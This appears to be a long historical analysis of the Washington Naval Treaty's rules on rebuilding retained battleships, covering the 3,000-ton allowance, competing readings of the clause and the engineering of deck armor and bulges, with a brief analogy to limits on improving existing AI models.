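# Limits on Rebuilding and Upgrading Existing Battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty, and What They Suggest for AI

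## Battleships, tonnage and the 1922 ban on new construction

The Washington Naval Treaty was an arms control agreement among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, signed on 6 February 1922 after a conference of about three months in Washington. They agreed to stop most battleship construction, scrap many of their existing ships, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936.

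They also agreed to limit changes to the ships each navy kept. A navy could give an old ship more protection against aircraft and submarines, up to a set weight, but with few exceptions it could not change the side armor or the main guns.

The case is relevant to legal limits on artificial intelligence because a cap on the computation used to train new models would leave existing models in their owners' hands. The owners could keep improving those models, much as the navies kept improving their battleships, and lawmakers would have to decide how much improvement to allow.

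### What a capital ship was

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser. A battleship combined the heaviest guns with the thickest armor. A battlecruiser was about as large and carried similar or somewhat lighter guns, but it had thinner armor so that it could go faster.

The American battleship *Washington*, launched from a New Jersey shipyard in September 1921, shows how large these ships were. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)* lists a length of 624 feet, a displacement of 32,600 tons, a crew of 1,354 and a speed of 21 knots, or about 24 miles an hour. Its eight largest guns were 16-inch, measured by the diameter of the bore. It also had twenty 5-inch guns and eight 3-inch anti-aircraft guns. Its builders stopped work two days after the delegates signed the treaty, and the ship never joined the fleet.

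Steel thick enough to stop a heavy shell was too heavy to use over the whole ship, so designers concentrated it. They ran a belt of vertical plate along the waterline, laid an armored deck across the top, and enclosed the ship's vital parts in an armored box called the citadel. According to Naval Gazing (2017), a naval history blog, this remained the basic pattern for as long as battleships existed.

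A shell fired from nearby flies on a flat path and hits the ship's side, which the belt protects, while a shell fired from a great distance comes down steeply and hits the deck, as a bomb does. During the 1910s navies got much better at aiming at distant ships, so they could expect to fight farther apart. Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 3* credits the US Navy with being the first to recognize that deck armor would matter more and to shift its emphasis from the belt to the deck. Torpedoes posed a different threat because they explode against the hull below the waterline. One way to protect an existing ship from them was to add a bulge, or blister, which is an extra outer compartment along the hull that makes a torpedo explode farther from anything vital.

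### Counting navies in tons

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty's unit is the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg). Weight is a crude but reasonable measure of fighting power, because guns, armor and engines are all heavy. A designer who wants more of one must build a bigger ship or take something else out.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, presided over the conference and proposed measuring navies by tonnage. In his opening speech, included in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he said American naval experts had advised that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of navies' relative strength. Allowances for smaller warships could then follow in proportion. This gave the delegates one number per country to bargain over, but it ignored quality, since a ton of a battleship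 designed in 1910 counted as much as a ton of one designed in 1920.

The delegates still had to agree on how to measure a ship's displacement, which changes with what it carries. They had trouble agreeing on fuel, because American ships needed enough to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. Counting fuel would have left an American ship with less weight for guns and armor than an Italian ship of the same tonnage. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes the compromise, a new measure called standard displacement. It is the weight of the ship fully manned and equipped for war, with ammunition, food and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship went to sea in that condition, and Naval Gazing's *Naval Measurements* puts the loaded weight at about 25 percent above the treaty figure in most cases.

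The new measure applied only to ships completed later. A ship already finished kept the tonnage its navy had assigned it, according to the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The official tonnages of the older ships were therefore measured by several national methods and are only roughly comparable.

### The bargain

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan instead of the usual courtesies. The Spectator (1921) reported that the plan would scrap 66 ships and leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on ships that Hughes offered to scrap. He argued that half measures would fail because each building program provoked another: "if competition continues, its regulation is impracticable."

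Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, attribute the other governments' willingness to listen mainly to money: France and Italy had war damage to repair, the American economy was in recession, and voters in the victorious democracies had little patience for another arms race. Japan's delegates wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but settled for 60 percent. In return, the Americans and the British agreed to build no new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

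The Japanese delegates also refused to give up the battleship *Mutsu*. The plan had marked it for scrapping, but it had just entered service, and schoolchildren had given money toward its cost. Japan kept the ship, but to maintain the balance, the United States could finish two more battleships with 16-inch guns, and Britain could build two new ones, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

The final text listed by name every capital ship that a power could retain. With the exceptions just described, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every other capital ship they had built or begun. A separate cap limited the total tonnage of the ships that would eventually replace the retained ones.

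| Power | Retained ships named in 1922 | Cap on replacement tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 tons |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 tons |
| France | 10 | 175,000 tons |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 tons |

The lists and the caps did not match exactly. The 22 British ships totaled 580,450 tons, and the fleet would still total 558,950 tons after the two new ships replaced four old ones. Britain would reach its cap only as it replaced the rest.

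No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons standard displacement or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. To stop navies from building battleships under another name, the delegates classed any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with a gun above 8 inches, as a capital ship unless it was an aircraft carrier. The size limit did not apply to existing ships, so Britain could keep the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons.

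The treaty halted new construction, in what people at the time called the naval holiday. For ten years from 12 November 1921, no power could lay the keel of a new capital ship, with three exceptions. Britain could build two new ships; France and Italy, whose fleets were old and small, could start replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931; and any power could replace a ship lost by accident. After the halt, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and could lay the replacement's keel after seventeen.

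Time's *18th Mensiversary* listed two dozen finished and unfinished American ships that the government had scrapped and sold in the first eighteen months. The ships had cost about $197 million and sold for about $2.3 million.

### From signature to expiry

- **6 February 1922.** The five powers sign the treaty.
- **17 August 1923.** They deposit their ratifications in Washington, and the treaty enters into force.
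- **22 April 1930.** The same powers sign the London Naval Treaty and agree to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 through 1936. France and Italy keep the right to build the ships they could have started in 1927 and 1929.
- **29 December 1934.** Japan gives notice that it will end the Washington treaty.
- **31 December 1936.** The treaty expires.

The 1930 agreement extended the ten-year halt on new construction to about fifteen years and cut the fleets again. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists three American ships, five British and one Japanese for disposal, though each navy could keep one of its listed ships, partly disarmed, for training. That left the United States and Britain with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine.

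In the note that accompanied Japan's formal notice in 1934, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and could not accept the treaty's continuation. Secretary of State Hull (1934) pointed out in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that every provision, including the limits on rebuilding old ships, stayed in force for two more years.

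### Why the halt made old ships worth improving

In September 1923, a month after the treaty took effect, Captain F. H. Schofield of the US Navy lectured at the Army War College on how it had affected American strategy. Schofield (1923), in *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, reckoned that the eighteen American capital ships would have to serve until 1934, and the newest of them until 1942. Because no better ships would replace them in the meantime, any faults they had in 1923 would remain in the next war unless the Navy fixed them.

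The eighteen ships had many weaknesses. Schofield considered only five of them suitably protected below the waterline, and he judged that any two torpedoes would disable one of the others. The world's navies had more than twenty destroyers for each of the eighteen ships, as well as close to 200 submarines. Some ships needed more deck armor against bombs, six still burned coal, and thirteen had guns that could not shoot as far as spotting aircraft could now direct their fire.

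Other navies were in a similar position. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes that many of the retained ships dated from designs of around 1910, before aircraft and submarines had become serious dangers. Most of the ships on the treaty's lists also predated the 1916 Battle of Jutland, the only major clash between the British and German battle fleets, so their designers could not use its lessons.

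Normally, new ships would have brought those lessons into the fleet. Schofield made this point about torpedoes. The American ships then under construction had much better underwater protection, but they had to be scrapped under the treaty, so the navy could only get that protection to sea by adding it to old ships.

Modernization was also inexpensive. Schofield estimated that modernizing all eighteen ships would cost $30 million, less than a tenth of what the United States had already spent on its unfinished ones, and thought the work would "probably double their value for war." He was asking for the money and gave no calculation behind the doubling, so that claim is best read as an advocate's guess. The cost comparison is more reliable. Before 1922 an admiral with money for a major refit could reasonably have considered putting it toward a new ship instead, but for the next decade the treaty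 mostly ruled that out.

Dockyards also lost work. Employment at the Norfolk Navy Yard in Virginia fell after the war because there were no new ships to build, according to Ports Vacation's *Battleship Revitalization and National Industry Recovery*, a local history page that draws on Navy material. In 1925 the Navy decided to modernize its older battleships, and Norfolk rebuilt six of them, starting with the *Texas*. Britain's private battleship builders fared worse. The halt in construction did them terrible damage, according to Naval Gazing. David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued at Washington for slow, continuous building instead.

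Only some of the effort that had gone into new battleships shifted to old ones, though. Navies had always updated their major warships, so some of this work would have happened without any treaty. Legislatures could also leave the savings unspent. When the head of the US Navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended battleship modernization in 1925 along with cruisers, longer-range submarines and carrier aviation, President Calvin Coolidge told the Navy to choose among them and cut its budget request, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

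Old battleships also had competition from other types of warship. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the carrier allowances were still mostly unused. Somogyi and Blanton argue that this room for carriers did much to encourage their construction and later dominance at sea. Hughes had promised to end naval competition, but Schofield thought the treaty had ended it only "along certain specified lines and left the door completely open" along all the others. He assumed that every power would improve its fleet as far as the text allowed.

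According to Osprey Publishing, the delegates included a provision for limited reconstruction of the retained ships because Britain and the United States both wanted to protect their older ships against submarines and aircraft.

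## What the reconstruction clause allowed and forbade

The reconstruction clause is a single paragraph, Chapter II, Part 3, Section I(d) of the treaty. The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922). The delegates put it among the rules for replacing old ships, after the paragraphs on when a navy could start a new ship and what it had to tell the other powers about it.

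### The text

The clause opens by barring every power from reconstructing a retained capital ship or an aircraft carrier "except for the purpose of providing means of defense against air and submarine attack." Whether a change was legal therefore depended on its purpose.

Deck armor stops long-range shells as well as bombs, so the purpose of adding it is hard to establish. Naval Gazing suggests that the delegates did not realize that it had both uses, but it is hard to believe that none of their naval advisers did.

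For the permitted purpose, a navy could fit bulges or "anti-air attack deck protection" if the increase in displacement "thus effected" did not exceed 3,000 tons for each ship. Read literally, "thus effected" means that the limit applied only to the weight of the bulges and deck armor, so the weight of new boilers or a taller mast would not count toward it.

The delegates also barred navies from altering a ship's side armor, or the caliber, number or "general type of mounting" of its main guns, even for defense. A mounting is the structure that holds a gun and lets the crew turn and raise it. Replacing two-gun turrets with three-gun turrets would presumably have broken this rule even if the number of guns stayed the same.

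France and Italy got an exception that let them increase their ships' armor and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches, "within the limits allowed for bulge." They could not change the number of guns or the type of mounting. Britain got a much narrower exception, which let it complete armor alterations that it had begun and then suspended on one ship, the battlecruiser HMS *Renown*.

Some of these limits were easier for a rival to check than others. Anyone with a good photograph could count a battleship's guns. Added weight was harder to judge, though it made a ship sit deeper in the water unless the builders also widened the hull. Rivals largely had to trust each other about the purpose of a change, and the treaty provided for no inspectors.

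### Why the delegates wrote it

Salmond, a judge, signed the treaty as New Zealand's delegate and reported on it to his government in July 1922. His report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), explains the clause as a way to prevent powers from evading the limits on new ships. Without it, a shipyard could have stripped an old battleship to its frames, built what amounted to a new one around them and called the work a refit. The clause's position among the rules on replacement fits that explanation. The permission to add bulges and deck armor served the separate aim of protecting the old ships.

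Salmond's summary differs from the treaty in several places. He applied the 3,000-ton limit only to bulges and listed deck armor as a separate permission with no weight limit. He left out the ban on changing the type of gun mounting and the exception for *Renown*. He also wrote that the ban on altering side armor and big guns did not apply to France or Italy, although they were exempt from only part of it.

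Salmond may simply have been abbreviating. The treaty does give his version of the weight limit some support, because the French and Italian exception refers to the limits allowed "for bulge" and does not mention decks. Still, the more natural reading is that the allowance covered both, since bulges and deck protection both appear immediately before the words "thus effected." The difference could have been large, because a navy that followed Salmond's version could have used all 3,000 tons for bulges and then added as much deck armor as the ship could carry.

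Salmond gave no reason for exempting France and Italy. The most likely reason is that their ships were so weak that improving them would have posed little threat to the three larger navies. The largest French ship on the list displaced 23,500 metric tons, making it lighter than fourteen of the eighteen American ships. Salmond noted that neither country had to scrap anything at the start, because their fleets were already within the agreed ratio.

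The *Renown* exception is easier to explain. Without it, the ban on altering side armor would have applied to the ship partway through its alterations. The exception also suggests that the delegates understood the ban to cover unfinished work, since Britain would not have needed special permission if navies had been free to finish any work begun before the signing. The delegates did not state whether the new armor would count against *Renown*'s 3,000 tons. Britain could expect to use the armor for many years, since the replacement schedule in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) kept the ship until 1940.

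### What they left out

The treaty defines capital ships, aircraft carriers, standard displacement and the ton, but not "reconstructed," "main armament," "side armor" or "general type of mounting." The reconstruction clause contains nothing about engines, speed, fuel, hull length, gun elevation, secondary guns (a battleship's smaller guns, mostly for use against destroyers) or fire control (the equipment for aiming guns at a distant target).

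The delegates did name some of these things in the rules for scrapping, which listed what a navy had to remove or destroy to make an old ship harmless. The list includes fire-control instruments, rangefinders and the machinery that works the gun mountings. A navy also had to remove either the side armor or the main engines. So the delegates knew that engines and fire control mattered to a ship's fighting power, but they did not add them to the list of things a navy could not change. They may have meant to permit such changes, or they may equally have left them out through haste or because nobody wanted to reopen a disagreement.

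The omissions allow two readings of the clause. On the strict reading, the opening ban covered all reconstruction except to defend a ship against aircraft and submarines, so new engines for higher speed were illegal even though the list of forbidden changes did not mention them. On the loose reading, that list was complete, and a navy could make any other change.

| Change to a retained ship | Strict reading | Loose reading |
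|---|---|---|
| Thicker side armor | No | No |
| Larger or more numerous main guns | No | No |
| New engines for more speed | No | Yes |
| Longer hull | No | Yes |
| Better fire control for the main guns | No, if the work counts as reconstruction | Yes |
| Greater elevation for the main guns | No | Yes, unless it changes the general type of mounting |
| New secondary guns for use against ships | No | Yes |
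| More anti-aircraft guns | Yes | Yes |

The anti-aircraft guns in the last row are a problem for an even stricter reading of the clause. They plainly serve the permitted purpose, but the only equipment the delegates expressly allowed was bulges and deck protection. If that list were complete, a navy could have armored a ship against bombers but not added a gun to shoot at them, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended that.

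### Which reading is better

The strict reading fits the clause's grammar better. The opening words forbid reconstruction except for one purpose, and Salmond summarized them the same way.

Even if the ban on reconstruction already ruled out bigger guns, the list of forbidden changes could still have stopped navies from using defense as a pretext. An admiral could have presented new main-gun mountings as air defense because they let the guns fire at aircraft, or a deeper belt as protection against torpedoes. This weakens one argument for the loose reading, that the delegates would have had no reason to forbid bigger guns twice.

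The exception for France and Italy gives the loose reading better support. It expressly allowed them to fit bigger main guns, which are not a defense against aircraft or submarines. If the opening ban applied independently to every change, it would still have prohibited those guns. The exception is attached to the list, so the delegates seem to have assumed that the list was what prohibited bigger guns. A strict reader has to say that the exception implicitly overrides the opening ban as well. That is possible, but it makes the ban less absolute than it first appears.

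What the clause forbade also depends on what counts as reconstruction. If the word means only major structural work, a navy could replace boilers or rangefinders in an ordinary refit without having to show any defensive purpose. When the delegates froze the fortifications of the western Pacific, they expressly allowed the customary repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment. They wrote no such exception for ships, so a very strict reader could conclude that a navy could not even replace a worn-out boiler with a better one. But many of these ships had to serve into the 1930s, so the delegates probably took routine replacement for granted.

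That still leaves no clear line between a refit and a reconstruction. Replacing one old boiler is maintenance, but replacing all of them with fewer, lighter ones and using the freed space and weight for something else is closer to redesigning the ship. A navy could also redesign a ship in stages, each of which looked like maintenance.

The strict reading fits the opening words better and the loose one fits the paragraph as a whole, so neither is clearly right. The British and American governments later disagreed about gun elevation, and the treaty named no court or arbitrator to settle such disputes. Under Article XXI the powers could amend the text by mutual agreement, either at a meeting called because one of them considered its security affected or at a conference on technical developments after eight years. Otherwise a government that disliked another's reading could only protest or negotiate.

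### How much 3,000 tons was

The allowance was the same for every ship, so it was a larger share of a small ship's tonnage than of a large ship's. The treaty rating in the table below is the tonnage the treaty listed for each ship.

| Ship | Owner | Treaty rating (tons) | 3,000 tons as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roma* | Italy | 12,400 | 24% |
| *Florida* | United States | 21,825 | 14% |
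| *Renown* | British Empire | 26,500 | 11% |
| *Maryland* | United States | 32,600 | 9% |
| *Mutsu* | Japan | 33,800 | 9% |
| *Hood* | British Empire | 41,200 | 7% |

The list gives *Roma* as 12,600 metric tons, which is about 12,400 of the treaty's long tons.

Some of the bigger ships could grow past the 35,000-ton limit for new capital ships. With the full allowance, *Maryland* would reach 35,600 tons and *Mutsu* 36,800. This was probably legal, since the limit applied to ships that a power acquired or constructed, and the treaty dealt with reconstruction separately.

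The added weight did not count toward the national caps either, because those applied to replacement tonnage. If each navy had used the full allowance on every ship on its 1922 list, the Americans would have added 54,000 tons, the British 66,000 and the Japanese 30,000. The British figure is nearly the weight of two new battleships of the largest permitted size, though it would have added much less fighting power than two new ships because none of it could go into heavier main guns or side armor. Still, it was a lot of growth to permit in a treaty that limited navies by tonnage. The allowance also depended on the number of ships, so it did not follow the agreed ratio of 5 to 5 to 3.

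### Measuring the increase

Checking whether a ship has gained 3,000 tons requires a starting weight. Standard displacement did not provide one for the retained ships, which kept their national ratings. When the conference's naval experts agreed on a common measure in early January 1922, the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922) described it as "a standard ton for the replacement programme."

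A navy could gain by mixing the two measures. Suppose a ship had a national rating of 30,000 tons, including 1,000 tons of fuel. Its standard displacement, which excludes fuel, would be 29,000 tons. Adding 4,000 tons of protection would raise its standard displacement to 33,000 tons. If the navy compared that figure with the old rating, the increase would appear to be exactly 3,000 tons. The treaty did not require the ship to be weighed in the same condition before and after rebuilding. It was also unclear whether a rebuilt ship counted as one "completed hereafter," in which case its owner would have had to rate it again by standard displacement.

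The starting figure could also be out of date, because ships grow heavier as their crews and dockyards add equipment. If a ship had gained 500 tons since its navy rated it, measuring from the rating would leave room for 2,500 tons of protection, while measuring from its actual weight would leave room for 3,000.

Published versions of the treaty differ even on the unit used for Japanese tonnages. The printing by His Majesty's Stationery Office marks only the French and Italian tonnages as metric. The version in *Foreign Relations of the United States* marks the Japanese ones as metric too, which would lower *Mutsu*'s rating by about 530 tons, more than a sixth of the allowance. The difference may be only a copying error.

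Navies also had to decide how to count weight they removed. Suppose a navy adds 4,000 tons of bulges and deck armor to a ship and removes 1,200 tons of old machinery. If "increase of displacement" means the net change, the ship has gained 2,800 tons and is within the 3,000-ton limit. If only the protective work counts, the ship is 1,000 tons over. The net method could also work against a navy. A ship that gained 3,000 tons of protection and 1,500 tons from heavier engines would pass if only the protection counted, but would fail under the net method because it gained 4,500 tons in total.

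The last uncertainty was whether the 3,000 tons covered the rest of a ship's life or each reconstruction. The delegates set the limit "for each ship" and gave no period, so the natural reading is that it covered the rest of the ship's life. A navy that added 2,000 tons to a ship in 1925 and another 2,000 in 1934 would then have broken the treaty. Both refits would have been legal if each reconstruction had its own allowance, but the limit would then have done little to restrict a ship like *Hood*, which Britain could keep until 1941.

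### Lexington and Saratoga

The United States also applied the clause to two unfinished aircraft carriers. Before the conference, the US Navy had started building six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers. The treaty required it to dispose of them, but Article IX allowed each power to convert two such ships into carriers. The normal limit for a carrier was 27,000 tons. At the suggestion of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, the delegates raised it to 33,000 tons for up to two carriers in each navy.

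Even the 33,000 tons allowed for a conversion was too little for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the Navy's designers expected to displace nearly 36,000 tons each. Halving the engine power would have met the limit but made the ships about 7 knots slower, which the Navy refused to accept. Instead the Americans claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for protection against aircraft and submarines, and added it to the 33,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for almost their entire careers.

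This argument had some merit. The reconstruction clause does mention aircraft carriers. If the Navy had completed the ships at 33,000 tons, it could arguably have brought them back to the yard a year later and added 3,000 tons of bulges and deck armor. Adding the protection during construction would have produced the same ship for less money, and saving money was the stated reason for letting navies convert these hulls.

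The treaty's wording counts against this reading, however. The allowance was for "existing tonnage," and the two ships were still under construction. The delegates distinguished between the two categories in the article on replacing carriers, which refers to tonnage "in existence or building." The ships were also not retained ships in the ordinary sense. Both were due for scrapping, and Article IX, the only provision that spared them, set its own limit of 33,000 tons.

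The rule for measuring new ships is a more serious obstacle. A new ship's standard displacement included all its armor, so protective plating on a new carrier counted toward the 33,000 tons from the start. If a navy could leave it out, it could by the same argument have built a new 38,000-ton battleship, and the 35,000-ton limit would have had little force.

It is also doubtful that protection caused the excess. The designers could have removed it by fitting smaller engines, so the extra 3,000 tons served speed as much as protection. Any large warship has thousands of tons of protective structure, so its owner can always attribute an excess of 3,000 tons to protection.

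The American reading also affected how much tonnage counted toward the national limit of 135,000 tons for carriers. According to *Carrier Evolution IV*, a history of carrier design, the two ships counted as 66,000 tons, which left 69,000 for later ones. At their real weight they would have used 72,000 tons and left 63,000. The Navy therefore gained 6,000 tons for future carriers as well as two larger ships, although the clause does not mention leaving protective weight out of the carrier total.

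The claim rested on a weak reading of the treaty, but the other powers let it stand, and *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service at about 36,000 tons each.

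## What 3,000 tons of deck armor and bulges could do

A square foot of steel plate one inch thick weighs about 40.8 pounds. The part of a large battleship that most needed an armored deck might be 400 feet long and 90 feet wide, or 36,000 square feet. One inch of armor over that area weighs 36,000 × 40.8 = 1,468,800 pounds, or about 656 tons. A navy that used the whole 3,000-ton allowance on the deck could add about 4.6 inches of armor. If it put 1,000 tons into bulges, it could add about 3 inches.

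That was a lot for an older ship. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that later designs followed, had an armored deck 1.75 inches thick, according to Naval Gazing. But the real gain was smaller than the thickness suggests, because dockyards often laid new plates on top of the old deck, and two plates generally resist a shell less well than one plate of the same total thickness. Osprey Publishing also questions how much extra plating and bulges could do for ships of such old design.

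The same weight would have added much more thickness to the ship's side armor. As a rule of thumb, Naval Gazing puts the deck's area at six times the belt's. The belt of the ship in this example would therefore cover 6,000 square feet, and each inch of it would weigh 109 tons. Thickening it by 4 inches would have taken less than a sixth of the allowance, but the ban on altering side armor ruled out this improvement.

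### Why shells and bombs hit the deck

The more steeply a shell falls, the larger a target the deck becomes. Suppose a ship's deck is 90 feet wide and its side stands 20 feet above the water. Viewed along the path of a shell falling at 5 degrees, the side is about 20 feet high and the deck adds only 8 feet (90 × sin 5°). At 30 degrees, the side shrinks to 17 feet and the deck grows to 45.

A shell falling more steeply also has less steel to get through. At 10 degrees to the horizontal, the slanting path through a 4-inch deck is 23 inches long, and the shell will probably glance off. At 30 degrees, the path is 8 inches long.

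Air resistance slows a shell, so it comes down more steeply than it went up. The British 15-inch gun could reach 23,700 yards at 20 degrees of elevation and 29,000 yards at 30 degrees, according to NavWeaps. At the longer range its shells therefore fell at more than 30 degrees.

Bombs fall more steeply than shells, but more slowly. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 4,000 feet lands at about 510 feet per second, while the 15-inch gun fired its shells at nearly 2,500. A bomb's energy rises in proportion to the height of the drop, so a pilot had to fly high to pierce a thick deck, which made it harder to hit the ship. A bomb took 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet, and a battleship at 21 knots moved almost 1,000 feet in that time, according to Time's summary of a 1925 report by the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body.

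### What a thicker deck did in a gun duel

Naval writers soon discussed the double use of deck armor openly, whatever the delegates had understood about it in 1922. A March 1926 article from the U.S. Naval Institute said that armor against steeply falling shells would work equally well against bombs, and treated protection against each as closely related design problems.

The size of the benefit can be estimated from a measure that the US Navy introduced in 1929, the immune zone. This is the band of ranges at which a given gun should be unable to pierce the armor around a ship's vital parts. Closer than the near limit, shells go through the belt. Beyond the far limit, they come down steeply enough to go through the deck. Naval Gazing gives figures from three American design studies of the 1930s, all calculated against a 14-inch gun:

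| Deck armor | Belt armor | Immune zone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 inches | 12.25 inches | 24,100 to 27,000 yards |
| 5.0 inches | 12.75 inches | 23,100 to 29,300 yards |
| 5.25 inches | 14 inches | 20,700 to 30,000 yards |

Thickening the deck from 4.5 to 5 inches moved the far limit out by 2,300 yards. Over 36,000 square feet, that extra half inch weighs 328 tons, about a ninth of the 3,000-ton allowance. These were designs for new ships and may have differed in other ways, so an old ship would not necessarily have gained as much. Still, a few hundred tons of deck armor could make a difference in a gun duel.

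The reconstruction clause barred most navies from thickening a battleship's belt armor, so they could not reduce the near limit, the range inside which shells would pierce the belt. They could still add deck armor to extend the far limit, the range beyond which plunging shells would pierce the deck. The purpose test did little to stop this, so the weight limit was the real restriction on deck armor.

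Even inside the immune zone, a hit could wreck unarmored parts of the ship and crack or loosen the armor, according to NavWeaps. At night or in bad weather, ships often met at ranges so short that no practical belt could protect them, and a thicker deck was little help against gunfire.

### What happens when a torpedo hits

Most torpedoes were set to strike below the armor belt. Water is much harder to push aside than air, so it confines the gas from an explosion, and the ship's plating may be the easiest thing for the gas to move. Thicker armor was a poor defense. According to NavWeaps, a torpedo that did hit the belt typically drove the plates inward and let water in behind them.

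Designers instead accepted that the explosion would enter the ship and tried to use up its energy before it reached the engines and magazines. Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 1* describes the layered system that they developed for oil-burning ships. From the outside inward, it was meant to work like this:

1. The explosion tears open the outer plating, and the gas expands into an empty compartment. Some gas also vents upward through the water in a column of spray.
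2. The gas and the broken pieces of plating reach compartments full of oil or water. The liquid spreads the pressure over a wider area and slows the fragments.
3. The steel walls between the compartments, called bulkheads, stretch and tear, which absorbs more energy. They have to be flexible, because a brittle wall would shatter and produce more fragments.
4. Another empty compartment gives the last of these walls room to bend inward.
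5. The innermost wall, the holding bulkhead, stays watertight and keeps the sea out of the ship's vital parts.

The distance from the outer plating to the holding bulkhead mattered most, because the blast weakens as it spreads. The best American system of the period was 17 feet deep, nearly twice the depth in earlier American battleships. Its designers made room for it with a more compact electric drive.

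Another NavWeaps article disputes this account of venting and argues that the gas bubble expands too fast for any upward escape to reduce the initial damage. In its view, the outer empty compartment is mainly useful against a mine that explodes some distance away. The article also describes a second blow, when the bubble collapses and a jet of water shoots through the hole the explosion has made.

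The test evidence is mixed on whether the outer compartment should be left empty. German experiments with coal-burning ships found that an empty space outside the coal bunkers helped. But according to Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 2*, the US Navy moved the liquid to the outside on some later battleships because its tests showed that this worked better. Designers had no reliable equations, and tests on small models could be misleading because explosive effects do not scale smoothly.

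A torpedoed ship could stay afloat but be unable to fight. In *Protection Against Underwater Attack*, the US naval constructor Schumacher (1923) thought that a modern capital ship could survive two torpedo hits but might lean by 12 to 15 degrees. Even an 8-degree lean toward the enemy would lower its guns enough to shorten their range by about 2,000 yards, put the belt underwater and expose the deck to shells. An opponent could then stay out of range and keep firing. His range figure looks low, since the British 15-inch gun lost 5,300 yards when its elevation fell from 30 degrees to 20. His argument helps explain Schofield's warning that two torpedoes would disable most American battleships, even if they did not sink them.

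The crew had to flood compartments on the opposite side to bring the ship upright. Schumacher wanted a trained group for this on every ship, and suggested that inspectors test the group by flooding compartments without warning. This training could improve a ship's underwater protection without using any of the 3,000 tons.

### What a bulge added

The engines and magazines of a finished ship left little room inside the hull for deeper underwater protection, so a bulge added the depth on the outside. The simplest bulge had an outer chamber full of air and an inner one that was open to the sea and filled with water. The British first used bulges during the First World War on ships that worked close to shore, where submarines and torpedo boats were a particular danger.

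According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, many ships with bulges were torpedoed in that war and none sank. The *Terror*, an 8,000-ton British ship built to bombard the coast, took three torpedoes and reached port under its own power. But the article was a defense of the battleship against its critics, and its best examples were slow, specialized ships that could carry very large bulges for their size. A battleship that had to keep up with a fleet could not necessarily carry bulges that large relative to its size.

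The British also tried filling bulges with sealed steel tubes, which were supposed to crush and absorb the blast. Naval Gazing reports that the tubes worked well enough for *Hood*'s bulges to be half the usual width, but that they rusted because nobody could get in to paint them. According to NavWeaps, the tubes had no value.

No bulge could protect the whole ship. The hull was too narrow near the ends for a deep protection system, and the rudders and propellers stayed exposed. The blast from a mine under the keel bypassed the bulge.

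### How bulges carried the weight of the deck

Added weight makes a ship sit deeper unless its hull also gets bigger. The hull of a battleship of *Maryland*'s size covers about 42,000 square feet at the waterline. A ton of seawater fills 35 cubic feet, so it takes about 100 tons to lower the ship by one inch. Adding 3,000 tons of deck armor and nothing else would lower it by about 30 inches. Some of its belt would be underwater, where it could not stop shells aimed at the side.

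Now suppose the navy also fits bulges. The watertight part on each side is 400 feet long, 20 feet deep and 5 feet wide. Together the two bulges have a volume of 80,000 cubic feet and displace about 2,290 tons of water. If their steel weighs 800 tons, they can support another 1,490 tons, enough for about 2¼ inches of deck armor with no change in draft (how deep the ship sits in the water). If the navy uses the full 3,000 tons, with 800 for the bulges and 2,200 for the deck, the ship sits only about 7 inches deeper.

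Besides keeping torpedoes at a distance, bulges therefore provided the buoyancy for armor that also helped against gunfire.

Deck armor made a ship easier to tip over because it sat high in the hull, and bulges countered this by making the ship wider. The stability a ship gets from its width grows with the cube of its width at the waterline. Navypedia lists the British *Queen Elizabeth* class as 27.6 meters wide before bulges and 31.7 meters after. If the bulges had widened the waterline along the ship's whole length, they would have increased this stability by about half. They did not run the full length, so the real gain was smaller.

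A bulge did much less for stability if it lay entirely below the waterline, because it did not widen the ship there. A very wide ship could be too stable and roll quickly, which made its guns harder to aim.

Bulges usually slowed a ship, because a wider hull is harder to push through the water. Naval Gazing calls the loss of speed slight, and a few ships did not slow down. A navy could restore the speed with stronger engines if it accepted the loose reading of the clause.

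It was also unclear whether the water inside a bulge counted as added weight. The treaty's definition of standard displacement, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, counts drinking water for the crew but does not mention seawater used as protection. When Britain built *Nelson* and *Rodney*, it left the water in their torpedo protection out of their treaty weight, according to Naval Gazing. A navy that applied the same method to its old ships could thicken the liquid layer and count only the steel around it.

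### Lighter boilers and gross or net weight

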